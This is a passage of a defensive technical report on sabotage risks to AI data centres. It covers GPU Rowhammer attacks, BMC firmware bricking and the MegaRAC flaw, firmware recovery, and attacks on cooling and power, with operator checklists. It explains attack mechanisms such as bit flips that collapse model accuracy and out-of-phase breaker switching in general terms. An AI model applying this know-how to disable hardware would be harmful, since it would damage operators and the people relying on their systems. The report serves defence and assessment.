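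Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this to the memory of a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 workstation card. They flipped only eight bits, but a single flip cut the accuracy of ResNet50, an image-recognition model, from 80% to less than 0.1%. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, were stored in a 16-bit format that uses five bits for an exponent. The flip changed the highest of those five bits from 0 to 1, which added 16 to the exponent and so multiplied the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

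The attacker had to share the GPU with the victim, and the GPU's error correction had to be off. The victim could repair the model by reloading it from disk. Training is a little more exposed because a corrupted model might overwrite a good copy, but the loss is still at step 2.

Attacks published in 2026 went further. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes using bit flips to alter the tables that control access to GPU memory, and then take over the whole computer. Turning on error correction stopped this attack but reduced speed by up to 10%. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then described a way to produce between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte with error correction off, compared with about 16 in the 2025 attack. Error correction on these cards can fix one wrong bit in a small block of data and detect two, but three may go undetected. With so many flips, some blocks contained two or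 three.

On an A6000 with error correction turned on, the new attack caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each error made the GPU unusable until someone reset it, which can take up to 20 minutes in the cloud. The researchers also gained full administrator rights over the host computer, which Chen and Oswald's attack requires. An operator therefore can't assume that a customer who rents GPU time as an ordinary user will be unable to gain those rights.

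NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), a US consortium that shares computing power for research, says the notice advises operators to keep error correction on but not rely on it alone. They should also restrict which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach, and watch for unusual numbers of memory errors.

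Whether the attack works depends on the memory, and most of the cards that researchers tried resisted it:

| Memory | NVIDIA GPUs tested | Bits flipped? |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Yes |
| GDDR6 | A10, L4, L40, laptop RTX 3080 | No |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | No |
| HBM2 | A30 | No |
| HBM2e | A100 | No, but only with the weaker 2025 attack |

Memory type does not fully explain the difference, since both vulnerable and resistant cards use GDDR6. The resistant cards may have better built-in defences against Rowhammer, or a more sophisticated attack may work on them. HBM, the stacked memory in most data-centre accelerators, is also vulnerable in principle. The 2025 paper cites laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 began to flip after about 20,000 activations of a row, compared with about 12,300 on the A6000.

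Rowhammer can also take a card out of service permanently without damaging it. After an uncorrectable error, an NVIDIA GPU permanently retires the affected row of memory and uses a spare one. If the spares run out, which happens at the ninth such error in one section of memory, the card reports that it qualifies for return to the manufacturer. Lin and colleagues could reach that point on their A6000 within 18 hours. An owner who followed the report would replace the card, which is step 5 on the repair scale, although the attack had not damaged its memory cells. As with Viasat's modems, a count of replaced cards would overstate the physical damage.

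### What is still uncertain about data-centre accelerators

The H100 and B200, two of NVIDIA's main data-centre accelerators, use the newer HBM3 and HBM3e memory, which neither of the Toronto team's papers tested. *GPUBreach* noted in May 2026 that nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on server GPUs with HBM2 or HBM3, but that NVIDIA's notice suggests the Hopper and Blackwell generations, which include the H100 and B200, may be affected. Cards of these generations that have error correction inside the memory chips use it automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. This makes an attack harder, though several wrong bits in one block could still defeat the error correction.

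Newer accelerators also handle memory faults better. The A100 and its successors can often confine an uncorrectable error to the affected program, so the GPU does not need a full reset. For certain Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA has a repair that permanently disables a faulty memory channel so the GPU can return to service. A fault that would have made an A6000 unusable may therefore be repairable in a diagnostic session on a Hopper GPU.

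Accelerators fail often enough on their own that a slow attack would be hard to detect. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) examined two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large research system with A40, A100 and H100 GPUs.

The 2025 study found that GPU memory ran more than 30 times longer between errors than the rest of the GPU hardware. It also projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20% more GPUs to cover failures. For a fleet of 10,000, that is 500 to 2,000 extra GPUs. An attacker who made the chips age a little faster would first use up these spares.

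The larger uncertainty is whether software can raise an accelerator's voltage enough to destroy it. Chen and Oswald were able to destroy Xeons because the voltage regulator had no fixed upper limit and a compromised BMC could send it commands. Either condition might be absent on a GPU board. Testing this is expensive, because a data-centre accelerator costs over a hundred times as much as the Xeons they destroyed. An operator can instead ask the supplier whether a hardwired circuit limits the voltage, and which of the server's computers can send commands to the regulators. If the circuit keeps the voltage within the chip's rated range, an attacker who controls all the software could still crash the accelerator or switch it off, but could not destroy it in seconds the way Chen and Oswald destroyed the Xeons.

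## Can erased or corrupted server firmware be restored?

Erased or corrupted firmware can usually be restored if the server keeps a protected copy or a technician can load a new one by hand. Whether anyone has to visit the machine depends largely on the baseboard management controller (BMC). According to the security company Greenbone, the BMC still works when the rest of the server has stopped responding, so administrators can use its separate network connection to reinstall the operating system and update the firmware that starts the host processors. NVIDIA's *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update* describes central tools that log in to the BMCs to update the servers in a rack. An intruder who corrupts the BMC therefore disables the tool the operator would normally use for the repair.

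### A server that could not start

In 2018 the security company Eclypsium recorded a demonstration of this on a real server. Eclypsium's *Remotely Bricking a Server* assumes that an attacker has already broken into the operating system. The researchers used ordinary update tools to install altered firmware on the BMC, which did not require a password. The altered firmware then erased the host's start-up firmware and essential parts of the BMC's own firmware. The server could not start, and the BMC could not repair it.

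Eclypsium called the damage irrecoverable, but its vice president of engineering, John Loucaides, described a repair in Dark Reading's *How to Remotely Brick a Server*. Someone would have to open each server, connect to it physically and load new firmware. This is step 4 on the repair scale, so the electronics survive. Loucaides thought most IT staff couldn't do this work. That is plausible for an ordinary company, but the owner of thousands of AI servers can afford to train or hire technicians.

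The demonstration used one server, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how many server models would have accepted the altered firmware. Eclypsium thought many manufacturers had similar weaknesses, but it sells firmware security, which gives it a reason to stress the danger.

The altered firmware can stay inactive until a set date or a signal. Loucaides expected that an attacker who wanted the most disruption would first infect as many components as possible. If one server is bricked, others that still work may therefore contain the same firmware.

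### The AMI MegaRAC flaw

Eclypsium later found a serious flaw in MegaRAC SPx, BMC software that the American company AMI supplies to many server makers. According to NIST's entry on the flaw, *CVE-2024-54085*, a remote attacker could bypass the BMC's login, which could lead to a loss of "confidentiality, integrity, and/or availability". The entry doesn't mention bricking, but a bricked server is a loss of availability because its owner can't use it.

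Eclypsium's *A Historic First* is more specific, listing altered firmware, endless restarts that operators could stop only by going to the machine, and voltages high enough to ruin hardware. An attacker who controls a BMC could plausibly cause the first two on many servers. The third depends on the board, as Chen and Oswald found when they tried to change processor voltages on five models.

At least one server used for AI, the HPE Cray XD670, had the flaw. The Hacker News (2025) lists it among the machines confirmed as vulnerable, and *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns*, a trade-press report reposted by GIXtools, notes that customers use it for AI. Network World reports that NVIDIA and Supermicro also use MegaRAC, though not all their servers were necessarily vulnerable. Dell was unaffected because it makes its own controller.

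AMI released a fix on 11 March 2025, but operators could not install it until their server maker had built it into its own firmware. HPE and Lenovo did so quickly, and The Hacker News reported at the time that there was no evidence of attacks. On 25 June CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and gave US civilian agencies until 16 July to fix or stop using the affected products. Attackers were therefore using the flaw within three and a half months of the fix's release, when some operators may still have been waiting for their server maker's version.

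CVE-2024-54085 was the first BMC flaw in CISA's catalogue, according to Eclypsium. CISA did not describe the attacks, so the listing shows that someone exploited the flaw but not that anyone bricked a server with it. Control of a BMC is just as useful for spying. CISA's assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2024-54085* rates the attack as one that attackers could automate, which matters for a large fleet.

The flaw affected MegaRAC version 12 before 12.7 and version 13 before 13.5. Server makers may number their own releases differently, so an operator should look for the CVE number in the maker's security notices.

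### What NIST expects of a server

NIST published its final guidelines on firmware in May 2018, as it announced in *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018). They rest on three principles: protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect any that happen anyway, and recover by restoring a good copy. Regenscheid's 2017 draft turns these principles into three grades of server:

| Grade | What the server's critical devices can do |
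|---|---|
| Protected | Block unauthorised changes, but not necessarily repair the damage if one gets through |
| Recoverable | Detect corruption and restore good firmware and settings |
| Resilient | Do all of this |

A critical device is one the server needs in order to start or work fully. A server may have tens or hundreds of small controllers with their own firmware, and losing one critical controller can keep the server from starting. An operator who reads that a server "follows the NIST guidelines" should ask which grade the maker means and which devices it covers.

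The difference between the grades matters for sabotage. A Protected server may detect corrupted firmware and refuse to start. This stops a spy from using the firmware but causes the outage a saboteur wants, which only recovery can shorten.

### Signed updates

Eclypsium's attack would probably have failed if the BMC had checked the altered firmware's signature before accepting it. To sign an update, the manufacturer runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short number that changes if any part of the file changes. The manufacturer then signs that number with a private key, which it keeps secret. The device has the matching public key, which can verify a signature but cannot create one.

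Regenscheid's draft requires a signature strength of at least 112 bits, so forging a signature should take around 2¹¹² operations. A computer performing a billion billion operations a second would need about 165 million years. An attacker is much more likely to steal the key or find a mistake in the code that checks the signature.

Someone with a stolen signing key can sign destructive firmware that every device using that key will accept. In 2023 a ransomware gang published private keys taken from the computer maker MSI, including keys for signing firmware. After such a theft, a manufacturer can send its devices a new public key, but only if the devices allow the stored one to be changed. Regenscheid notes that a changeable key is also easier to tamper with. A permanent key avoids that problem but makes the theft of the signing key very hard to remedy.

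Mistakes in the signature-checking code have affected server BMCs. In January 2025 Supermicro fixed a flaw that could let a BMC accept altered firmware as genuine. In September the security company Binarly reported a way around that fix, along with a second flaw of the same kind, and Supermicro released new firmware. An attacker needed administrator access to the BMC to use either flaw, but the signature check is meant to stop even an intruder with that access from installing altered firmware.

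An attacker may be able to use an old version of the manufacturer's firmware without altering it. The old version has a valid signature, and it may also have a flaw that later versions fixed. The draft therefore says that devices should be able to block unauthorised returns to vulnerable versions. Blocking every return to an older version would prevent operators from undoing a faulty update. One of the draft's suggestions is to allow returns only when someone is physically at the machine.

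A signature check also doesn't protect firmware if malware can write to the memory chip by another route. An attacker can erase firmware without a valid replacement, so the chip has to refuse every change that does not come through the update process. The settings that firmware depends on need similar protection. Regenscheid warns that malicious software can use a device's normal interface to make changes that are correctly formatted but wrong, much as the attacker on Viasat's network used valid commands. Some devices also keep internal records, such as which parts of a memory chip are wearing out, and losing these can put the device permanently out of service. The draft says that no other part of the server should be able to write to these records.

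### The check at start-up

If corrupted firmware gets past these protections, the server can still detect it before running it. A protected component called the root of trust checks firmware at start-up and, in some designs, restores a good copy. It checks the next piece of software, which may check the one after that, and so on up to the operating system.

Nothing in the server can detect a root of trust that isn't working as intended, so manufacturers have to design it especially carefully. They often put its code in read-only memory, which neither malware nor the manufacturer can change, so a bug in that code may last as long as the hardware. The alternative is a root of trust that accepts signed updates, which lets the manufacturer fix bugs but could also let an attacker with stolen signing keys change the code.

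Older servers may have no such check. Intel's Platform Firmware Resilience uses a separate chip to verify firmware before any of it runs. The chip also blocks malicious traffic between components and can restore corrupted firmware from a protected copy. But Intel introduced it as an option for platforms built around its third-generation Xeon processors, released in 2020 and 2021, so even a server of that generation may not have it.

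### The second copy and automatic recovery

To restore itself, a device needs a good copy of its firmware stored where malware cannot reach it. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* calls this a "golden" copy. It may be on a second memory chip or in a protected part of the main one. A copy that the BMC can overwrite is useful after a failed update, but it will not help against an attacker who controls the BMC.

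Regenscheid's draft distinguishes automatic recovery from recovery that requires a person. Automatic recovery is faster after a mass attack because thousands of servers can repair themselves at once. But it may restore the firmware version that the attacker exploited, which the attacker can then break again. It can also overwrite evidence of the attack, as staff at the Polish heat plant did when they reset their controllers. The draft recommends saving the corrupted firmware first where possible. An operator can avoid repeated attacks by updating the protected copy after each important security fix and closing the attacker's route in before reconnecting the servers to the network.

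Many small devices have no room for a second copy of their firmware and have to fetch one over the network. This works for an isolated fault, but after an attack the network may be down or under the attacker's control. The draft therefore recommends that devices support both local and network recovery.

This kind of recovery restores only firmware and its settings. The operator still has to reinstall a wiped operating system and reload any AI model that was on the disks.

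### Reprogramming by hand

When automatic recovery fails or does not exist, a technician may be able to load the firmware in person. Some boards have a button or jumper for this, while on others the technician has to connect a programming tool to the memory chip. The draft allows a device to accept firmware this way without the usual signature check if the device can confirm that someone is physically present. A remote console does not count as confirmation, because malware could imitate it.

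This lets the operator recover when an attacker has defeated every remote method. It also lets a dishonest employee install malicious firmware, so it depends on good physical security.

To repair firmware by hand, a technician needs the right firmware file. If the only copy was on a server that the attacker wiped, the operator has to get another from the manufacturer. Reprogramming the main firmware chip will not help if the attacker has corrupted a controller that only the manufacturer can reprogram. The operator then has to return or replace the board (step 5).

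### How far NVIDIA's systems and Caliptra provide this

NVIDIA's data-centre systems use several roots of trust, some internal and some external. NVIDIA treats the external root of trust in the DGX B200 as a component with its own firmware, and GPU boards can have one too. Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support page for a server with H100 GPUs, covers a failed update to the root of trust on the GPU board. Secure Boot, a different protection that restricts what the operating system can do to hardware, caused the failure, and Dell's remedy was to switch it off. One protection can therefore interfere with another, and an operator who switches one off for maintenance has to remember to switch it back on.

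The root of trust's firmware is much smaller than the firmware it protects. For the switches that connect GPUs in a GB200 rack, NVIDIA lists a file of 225 kilobytes for the root of trust and 65 megabytes for the BMC. The smaller program is easier to check thoroughly for bugs. It also takes about 15 seconds to update, compared with 12 minutes for the BMC.

NVIDIA also uses signed updates. Its *Appendix* for BlueField-2, a network card with its own processor and BMC, has administrators load a signed BMC image. But signed updates and a root of trust do not guarantee that a component will restore its own firmware after an attack. An operator should ask NVIDIA or the server maker which components do this and where each one keeps its good copy.

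Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into data-centre chips, including CPUs, GPUs and TPUs, according to *Caliptra* by CHIPS Alliance, the open-source hardware group that maintains the code. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025). Because anyone can read the design, outside researchers can look for mistakes in it, which is harder with a manufacturer's private code.

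Whether Caliptra can help restore firmware depends on its version. The first version gave a chip a verifiable identity and recorded what firmware the chip had started, so that the operator could check the record remotely. CHIPS Alliance deliberately left updates, protection and recovery to other parts of the server. A chip with this version could report that its firmware was wrong but could not use Caliptra to repair it. For version 2.0, CHIPS Alliance added roots of trust for updates and for recovery.

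The newer version also supports streaming boot, in which a chip receives its firmware from another component as it starts. ABI Research, an analyst firm, describes this as a recovery feature and reports that cloud companies increasingly build Caliptra into their hardware. A chip that starts this way depends less on firmware in its own flash memory, where an attacker could corrupt it. But it depends on the component that supplies the firmware, so that component needs a protected copy.

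Operators cannot add Caliptra to chips they already own, because it is built into the silicon. It also does not protect a whole server, which contains many other devices. OpenPRoT, a related open project, aims to cover the wider platform and bases its work on NIST's guidelines. But in June 2026, the sections of OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency* on how the platform and its connected devices would recover still contained only "TBD".

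### Who can reach the BMC

An attacker must be able to reach the BMC to exploit its flaws. *Safety instructions for AMI MegaRAC SPx CVE-2024-54085*, from the German server maker Thomas-Krenn, tells customers to put the management port on a separate network not accessible from the internet. Not all owners do this. *July 2 Advisory*, from the internet-scanning company Censys, shows a MegaRAC login page exposed online.

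A separate management network still leaves servers exposed if too many people and machines can use it. Eclypsium warns that an attacker who takes over one BMC may be able to spread to others on the same network and force thousands of servers to restart continuously. It also finds that many organisations leave BMCs with default passwords and old firmware. The operator can limit the damage by dividing the management network into small parts, giving each server its own password and preventing BMCs from connecting to one another.

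Attackers can also reach the BMC from the server's own operating system, as Eclypsium demonstrated in 2018, and a separate management network would not prevent this. This is a particular concern for cloud companies that rent out whole servers, because the customer controls the operating system. In 2019 Eclypsium demonstrated that malicious BMC firmware could stay on such a server after one customer left and affect the next. A cloud company should check or reload the firmware between customers, and block the customer's access to the BMC where the hardware allows it.

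### Could the manufacturer disable the hardware?

In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain whether its H20 chips had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer. NVIDIA had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the agency suspected the chips contained a remote kill switch and demanded documents.

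NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that NVIDIA's chips have no kill switches and should not have them. He argued that a built-in way to disable chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", since anyone who learned to use it could disable them. He was also addressing the United States. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require technology to track chips and leaves room for kill switches later, according to a press report on Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*.

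Reber's argument against kill switches is sound, but his denial is hard for outsiders to verify, and NVIDIA has a strong commercial reason to make it. The Chinese agency's accusation is not proof either.

A manufacturer could do a lot of harm without a hidden switch, because it holds the keys that sign firmware. If it signed a destructive update, willingly or under government orders, its devices would accept the update as genuine, but the owner would still have to install it. In Regenscheid's draft, too, the manufacturer's signature shows where an update came from, but permission to install it normally belongs to the owner. An operator who tests each update on a few machines first, and does not let the manufacturer install updates directly, would probably lose only those machines. However, a destructive program set to start months later could pass the test.

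### A checklist for the operator

The operator should answer these questions separately for every component the server needs, including the BMC, the BIOS, the GPU board and the network cards. The worst result for any component is the result for the whole server. The safest assumption is that the attacker has administrator rights over both the operating system and the BMC.

The operator should test the answers on a spare server where possible, because a protection may exist but be switched off, as the signature check was on the Hitachi controllers in Poland.

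| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the component restore itself from a copy that neither the operating system nor the BMC can change? | It recovers without a visit. Check that the copy includes the latest security fixes. | Go to question 2. |
| 2. Can an administrator still load signed firmware over the network, even if the BMC is corrupted? | It recovers remotely (step 3). | Go to question 3. |
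| 3. Can a technician load firmware by hand, and does the operator have the tool, the instructions and an offline copy of the file? | It recovers by hand (step 4). | Go to question 4. |
| 4. Will the manufacturer reprogram the board, or can it supply a new one? | The server is out of service until the board arrives (step 5). | The server does not recover. |

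## Can an attack on cooling or power damage the machines?

An attack on cooling or power could stop every server in a building, but the servers would normally switch themselves off before the heat ruined their processors. There is better evidence that an attack could do lasting damage to the power or cooling equipment itself. In 2007, US engineers wrecked a generator just by disconnecting it from the grid and reconnecting it.

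### How heat leaves an AI rack and how power reaches it

Nearly all the electricity an AI server uses turns into heat. In Lenovo's version of the GB300 rack, liquid carries away 118 kilowatts of heat and air carries away 18. According to *Designing for AI Workloads*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, the coolant distribution unit transfers heat from the liquid to the building's water without mixing the two. The building's water carries the heat to chillers or cooling towers, which release it outdoors.

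Electricity arrives through a transformer, which lowers its voltage, and switchgear, which directs it around the site and disconnects faulty circuits. It then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries keep the servers running until the generators start. Distribution units divide the power among the racks.

| Stage | What controls it |
|---|---|
| Coolant in the rack | The BMC detects leaks inside a server; the building management system detects leaks elsewhere in the rack |
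| Coolant distribution unit | Its own controller, which sets the speed of the pumps |
| Building water, chillers and towers | Industrial controllers, supervised by the building management system |
| Transformers and switchgear | Protection relays, supervised by a power monitoring system |
| UPS and generators | Their own controllers, often with a network card for remote management |
| Rack power | Controllers in the distribution units and power shelves |

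The building management system is the central program staff use to run the plant. It used to have little connection to the servers, but operators increasingly link the two. Data Center Frontier's *AI Infrastructure and Liquid-cooled Controls Design* (2025), a sponsored article, describes a design that connects the building and power systems to NVIDIA's cluster software. NVIDIA recommends that these systems cut power to a leaking rack and close its coolant valves. If a leak affects a whole row, they should stop every rack in it. A false alarm could therefore cause a large outage, though it would not harm the servers.

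### What happens when the cooling stops

In *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia stopped both coolant pumps in a rack of 14 CPU servers. At full load, with the coolant at 45°C, the processors in the most powerful servers began to throttle after 23 seconds. With the coolant initially at 20°C, they took 34 seconds, and an idle server took at least five minutes. Once a processor throttled, its temperature levelled off, and the server survived but was too slow to be useful. The researchers restarted the pumps before the heat could do any damage, so the experiment does not show what a longer stoppage would have done.

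Those servers date from before 2017, and their processors were rated at no more than 160 watts. A GPU in a GB300 rack can use more than 1,000 watts. ASHRAE, the engineering society that publishes temperature guidelines for data centres, says the effect of this higher power needs further study. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* claims that a high-power chip can reach its limit less than a second after the pumps lose power. Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) says only "seconds". Both companies sell cooling equipment, but a chip that produces several times as much heat should certainly have less time than the CPUs in the experiment. Staff cannot respond within seconds, so whether the chip is damaged depends on automatic protection.

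If the chillers stop but the pumps keep running, the water in the pipes absorbs heat for a while. It warms at a rate of P/(mc), where P is the heat entering it, m is the mass of water and c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram by one degree, about 4.2 kilojoules. Suppose ten racks put 1.3 megawatts into 1,000 litres of water. The water warms by about 0.3°C a second, or 10°C in half a minute. With a tank holding another 10,000 litres, the same rise would take nearly six minutes. ASME says designers sometimes add a small tank or enlarge the pipes for this reason.

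A power cut can cause this kind of gap in cooling without any attack. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, by the engineering consultancy Cundall, explains that the pumps can switch to battery power while the chillers wait to restart on generators, and the water warms in the meantime.

### Why lasting damage needs several failures

For a loss of cooling to destroy an accelerator, all of these protections would have to fail:

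1. Standby pumps or coolant units do not take over.
2. The chip does not throttle, or throttling does not reduce its heat enough.
3. The chip's thermal shutdown does not work.
4. Neither the server, the building management system nor the staff cut the power in time.

An intruder in the building management system might defeat the first protection and part of the last. The second and third are in the server, so an attacker would need control of both the plant and the servers. Even that might not be enough, because the server's thermal shutdown often doesn't depend on software.

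The parts around the chip are more vulnerable. Vertiv warns that memory, power regulators and storage may not have the same protection. An accident at a Microsoft data centre in Texas supports this warning, at least for storage. On 4 September 2018, nearby lightning disturbed the data centre's power supply and shut down its cooling. Some equipment overheated before the automatic shutdown could finish. Microsoft reported damage to a significant number of storage servers and a few network devices and power units. Full recovery took about three days.

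On 30 August 2023, a dip in the grid's voltage stopped the chillers at a Microsoft data centre near Sydney. The night staff could not restart enough of them by hand in time, so they shut down servers to reduce the heat. Some storage equipment needed new parts, and full recovery took about two days. Cooling also failed at a Google data centre in London during the July 2022 heatwave, and Google turned off part of the site to protect the machines. Its services recovered fully within two days.

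None of the three accidents is known to have destroyed large numbers of processors. They affected ordinary cloud servers, so they are an imperfect guide to liquid-cooled AI racks, which heat up faster but also shut down faster. Still, they suggest that an assessor should expect an outage of days, with some damage at step 5, and should look at storage as well as GPUs.

A badly run cooling system can also damage machines slowly. StorageReview's *ASHRAE TC 9.9 Flags Four Ways Direct-to-Chip Cooling Loops Go Wrong* reports a warning that coolant loops can depart from their design unnoticed and cause damage months later. The causes include coolant chemistry and filtration, which software has little direct control over. But an attacker might hide an accidental problem from staff by falsifying sensor readings.

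### The Aurora generator test

A generator and the grid both produce a voltage that rises and falls many times a second. Before connecting them, an operator has to match their voltage, frequency and phase, which is the point each has reached in its cycle. If both have voltage V but their phases differ by an angle δ, the voltage between them is 2V sin(δ/2), which is V at 60° and 2V at 180°. Connecting them that far out of phase sends a very large current through the generator and wrenches its rotor towards the grid's phase.

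In March 2007, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory deliberately damaged a 3.8 MVA diesel generator, according to GE Digital Energy's *Aurora Vulnerability Mitigation Techniques using UR Technology* (2015). The test, known as Aurora, was for the US Department of Homeland Security. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, explains that the engineers repeatedly opened the circuit breaker between the generator and the grid and closed it out of phase. The mechanical stress eventually damaged the generator. The test showed, three years before Stuxnet was discovered, that an attacker who controlled a breaker could damage heavy machinery.

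Accounts differ on whether the engineers removed protection for the test. GE Digital Energy says the test had no synchronism check, a relay function that stops a breaker from closing when the phases differ, and that the engineers assumed an attacker had already defeated it. Power Magazine says the engineers planned the test to reflect real conditions and disabled no such relays. Both could be right if the breaker in the test never had a synchronism check. Control Global's *Misconceptions about Aurora* argues that an ordinary synchronism check would not have prevented the damage.

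Manufacturers later introduced relays designed to detect this kind of switching and disconnect the machine before the first damaging reconnection. Control Global explains that operators could not just make their existing relays more sensitive, because the relays would then trip during harmless disturbances. An assessor should check whether a site has the newer relays, since a generator can run normally without them.

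A single out-of-phase connection does not always cause obvious damage. *A Tale of Two Out-of-Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro* (Nagpal, Gu and colleagues, 2022) describes a generator at a Canadian utility that was connected to the grid 180° out of phase without the staff realising.

A data centre's backup generators are switched off most of the time, which limits an attacker's opportunities. Generators that run alongside the grid, or supply a site continuously, are more exposed. Control Global says the same attack can affect other rotating equipment connected to the grid, which could include the motors of large pumps and chillers. GPUs have no rotor to damage, and the UPS and the servers' power supplies stand between them and the grid.

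### Weaknesses in power and cooling controls

An intruder who wants to attack cooling or power equipment first needs access to its controllers. On 9 June 2026, the security company Claroty announced flaws in two data-centre products. Its *New Research Reveals Vulnerabilities in Data Center Equipment* (2026) covers network cards for Vertiv's UPS devices and a Trane controller for heating, ventilation and cooling. An attacker could use the Vertiv flaws to turn off everything the UPS powers, according to Facilities Dive. The Trane flaws could give an outsider complete control of a building management system.

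Claroty also warned that a cooling failure could damage expensive hardware, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical HVAC and UPS Vulnerabilities Could Let Hackers Disrupt Data Centers*. Such damage is possible only if the servers' thermal protection also fails, so an outage is the more likely result of either attack.

Fixes exist for both products. CISA's *Vertiv Liebert RDU101 and UNITY* listed corrected firmware on 20 May 2025, more than a year before Claroty's announcement. CISA's *Trane Tracer SC, Tracer SC+, and Tracer Concierge* (March 2026) covers five flaws. Trane corrected three in a new software version and addressed the other two with additional security controls, so operators should ask Trane whether any of those controls require action on site. CISA knew of no attacks using either set of flaws when it published the notices.

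Claroty's *State of CPS Security* estimates how easily attackers might reach such equipment. Claroty analysed about 175,000 power, cooling and other infrastructure devices in data centres and found 993 directly exposed to the internet. The report gives this share as 0.4%, although 993 out of 175,000 is nearly 0.6%. Another 18% were "one hop" away, meaning they communicated with a system that made risky connections to the internet. That share was 33% for cooling equipment and 41% for power distribution units.

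These percentages don't show how many devices an attacker could take over, because a firewall or password may still block access. Claroty also sells protection for this equipment. Its finding that 88% of building management systems use insecure protocols is more worrying, because many of these protocols do not check who sent a command. An intruder who reaches the right network may therefore not need a software flaw.

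CISA warns in *Mitigating Attacks Against Uninterruptible Power Supply Devices* that attackers have gained access to internet-connected UPS devices, which supply backup power, often because the owners had not changed the default password. Claroty reports that the Russian hacktivist group Killnet claimed in April 2026 to have access to 120,000 of these devices.

### Bit2Watt and sudden changes in load

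An attacker might disturb the power supply without breaking into the plant's controllers. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) considers a customer who rents many GPUs and switches them between heavy and light work in sync, so that their power demand rises and falls together.

Two effects could make this worse. First, a server's power supply is designed to deliver constant power. Since current is power divided by voltage, a fall from 225 to 195 volts makes the server draw about 15% more current, which can pull the voltage down further. Ji and colleagues confirmed this behaviour on a cluster of about 100 GPUs, where voltage changes of more than 10% altered the power by only about 1%. Second, the control circuits in inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, can amplify disturbances at certain frequencies.

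The most alarming results come from simulations:

| System | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPUs | Measured | Power rose and fell up to 6,000 times a second |
| Six GPUs on an 8-kilowatt test grid, about 40% solar | Measured | The servers' power supplies absorbed much of the fastest variation, but slower distortion appeared at the UPS |
| 1,000 GPUs on a 1-megawatt grid, 90% renewable | Simulated | Current distortion reached 46.8%, and the grid became unstable |
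| Model of the European transmission network | Simulated | A disturbance equal to 2% of demand led to the loss of about 81% |

Distortion here measures how far the current departs from a smooth wave. Ji and colleagues use a guideline of 13%, but simulated distortion was still 19.6% with only 10% renewable power.

In the 1-megawatt simulation, 1,000 gaming cards change their load in perfect unison on a small local grid, where most of the remaining demand resembles household appliances. A large AI data centre usually has a much stronger grid connection. The simulated change in load also looks too large. The cards Ji and colleagues measured varied by 204 to 265 watts each, so 1,000 of them could vary by at most 265 kilowatts. The published formula for the simulation varies by 400 kilowatts and falls as low as minus 150 kilowatts, which would mean the GPUs were sending power back to the grid.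 If the simulation used the formula as printed, it overstates the danger.

The European result should be read with even more caution, because 2% of that network's demand is several gigawatts, more than any single AI data centre draws today.

Even if the attack worked, the most likely effect on the servers would be an outage. Ji and colleagues calculate that doubling the current would trip a typical protection relay in about two seconds. They also calculate that the distorted current would cause 17.8% more heating, which could age UPS and distribution equipment faster. They do not report destroying any equipment in their experiments.

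Grid disturbances have already affected data centres on a large scale. In July 2024 a power-line fault in northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to backup power, and the grid suddenly lost some 1,500 megawatts of demand. The switch protected the data centres but left grid operators with far more power than they needed.

### Comparing damaged plant with damaged accelerators

A transformer costs far less than the accelerators it supplies, but losing it can delay an AI project for longer than losing them. A transformer that supplies 50 megawatts of computing can power about 350 racks at 142 kilowatts each. Those racks would hold about 25,000 GPUs, worth around $1 billion at $40,000 each, while the transformer might cost a few million dollars. If it fails and the site has no other supply, all the GPUs are idle. A large transformer can take more than a year to replace, and each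 idle week loses as much computing as nearly 500 GPUs would do in a year.

Ji and colleagues report that large data centres usually have two independent power feeds, either of which can carry the essential load. If the second feed is working, losing the transformer might not reduce computing at all, though a second failure would then be much more serious. An attacker who can reach both feeds through the same control system removes much of the benefit of the spare feed.

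Losing a coolant distribution unit affects fewer machines, perhaps 700 GPUs, and a site with a spare could have them running again quickly. A damaged backup generator stops no machines until the grid fails, unless the site normally runs on its own generators. The assessor should therefore work out how many GPUs depend on each piece of equipment and how long replacing it would take.

### Protections

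A hard-wired interlock protects best against malicious commands. For example, a temperature switch can cut a pump's power directly, so an intruder in the building management system can't cancel the shutdown. Engineers also have to choose what the equipment should do when its controls fail. Alkharabsheh and colleagues used a valve that opens if it fails, so that a fault would not block water to the rack.

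Interlocks can cause outages by shutting down equipment that is still working. An operator who wants fewer interruptions may be tempted to bypass them or set their limits too high. The assessor should find out whether anyone has done this, and whether software can change the limits.

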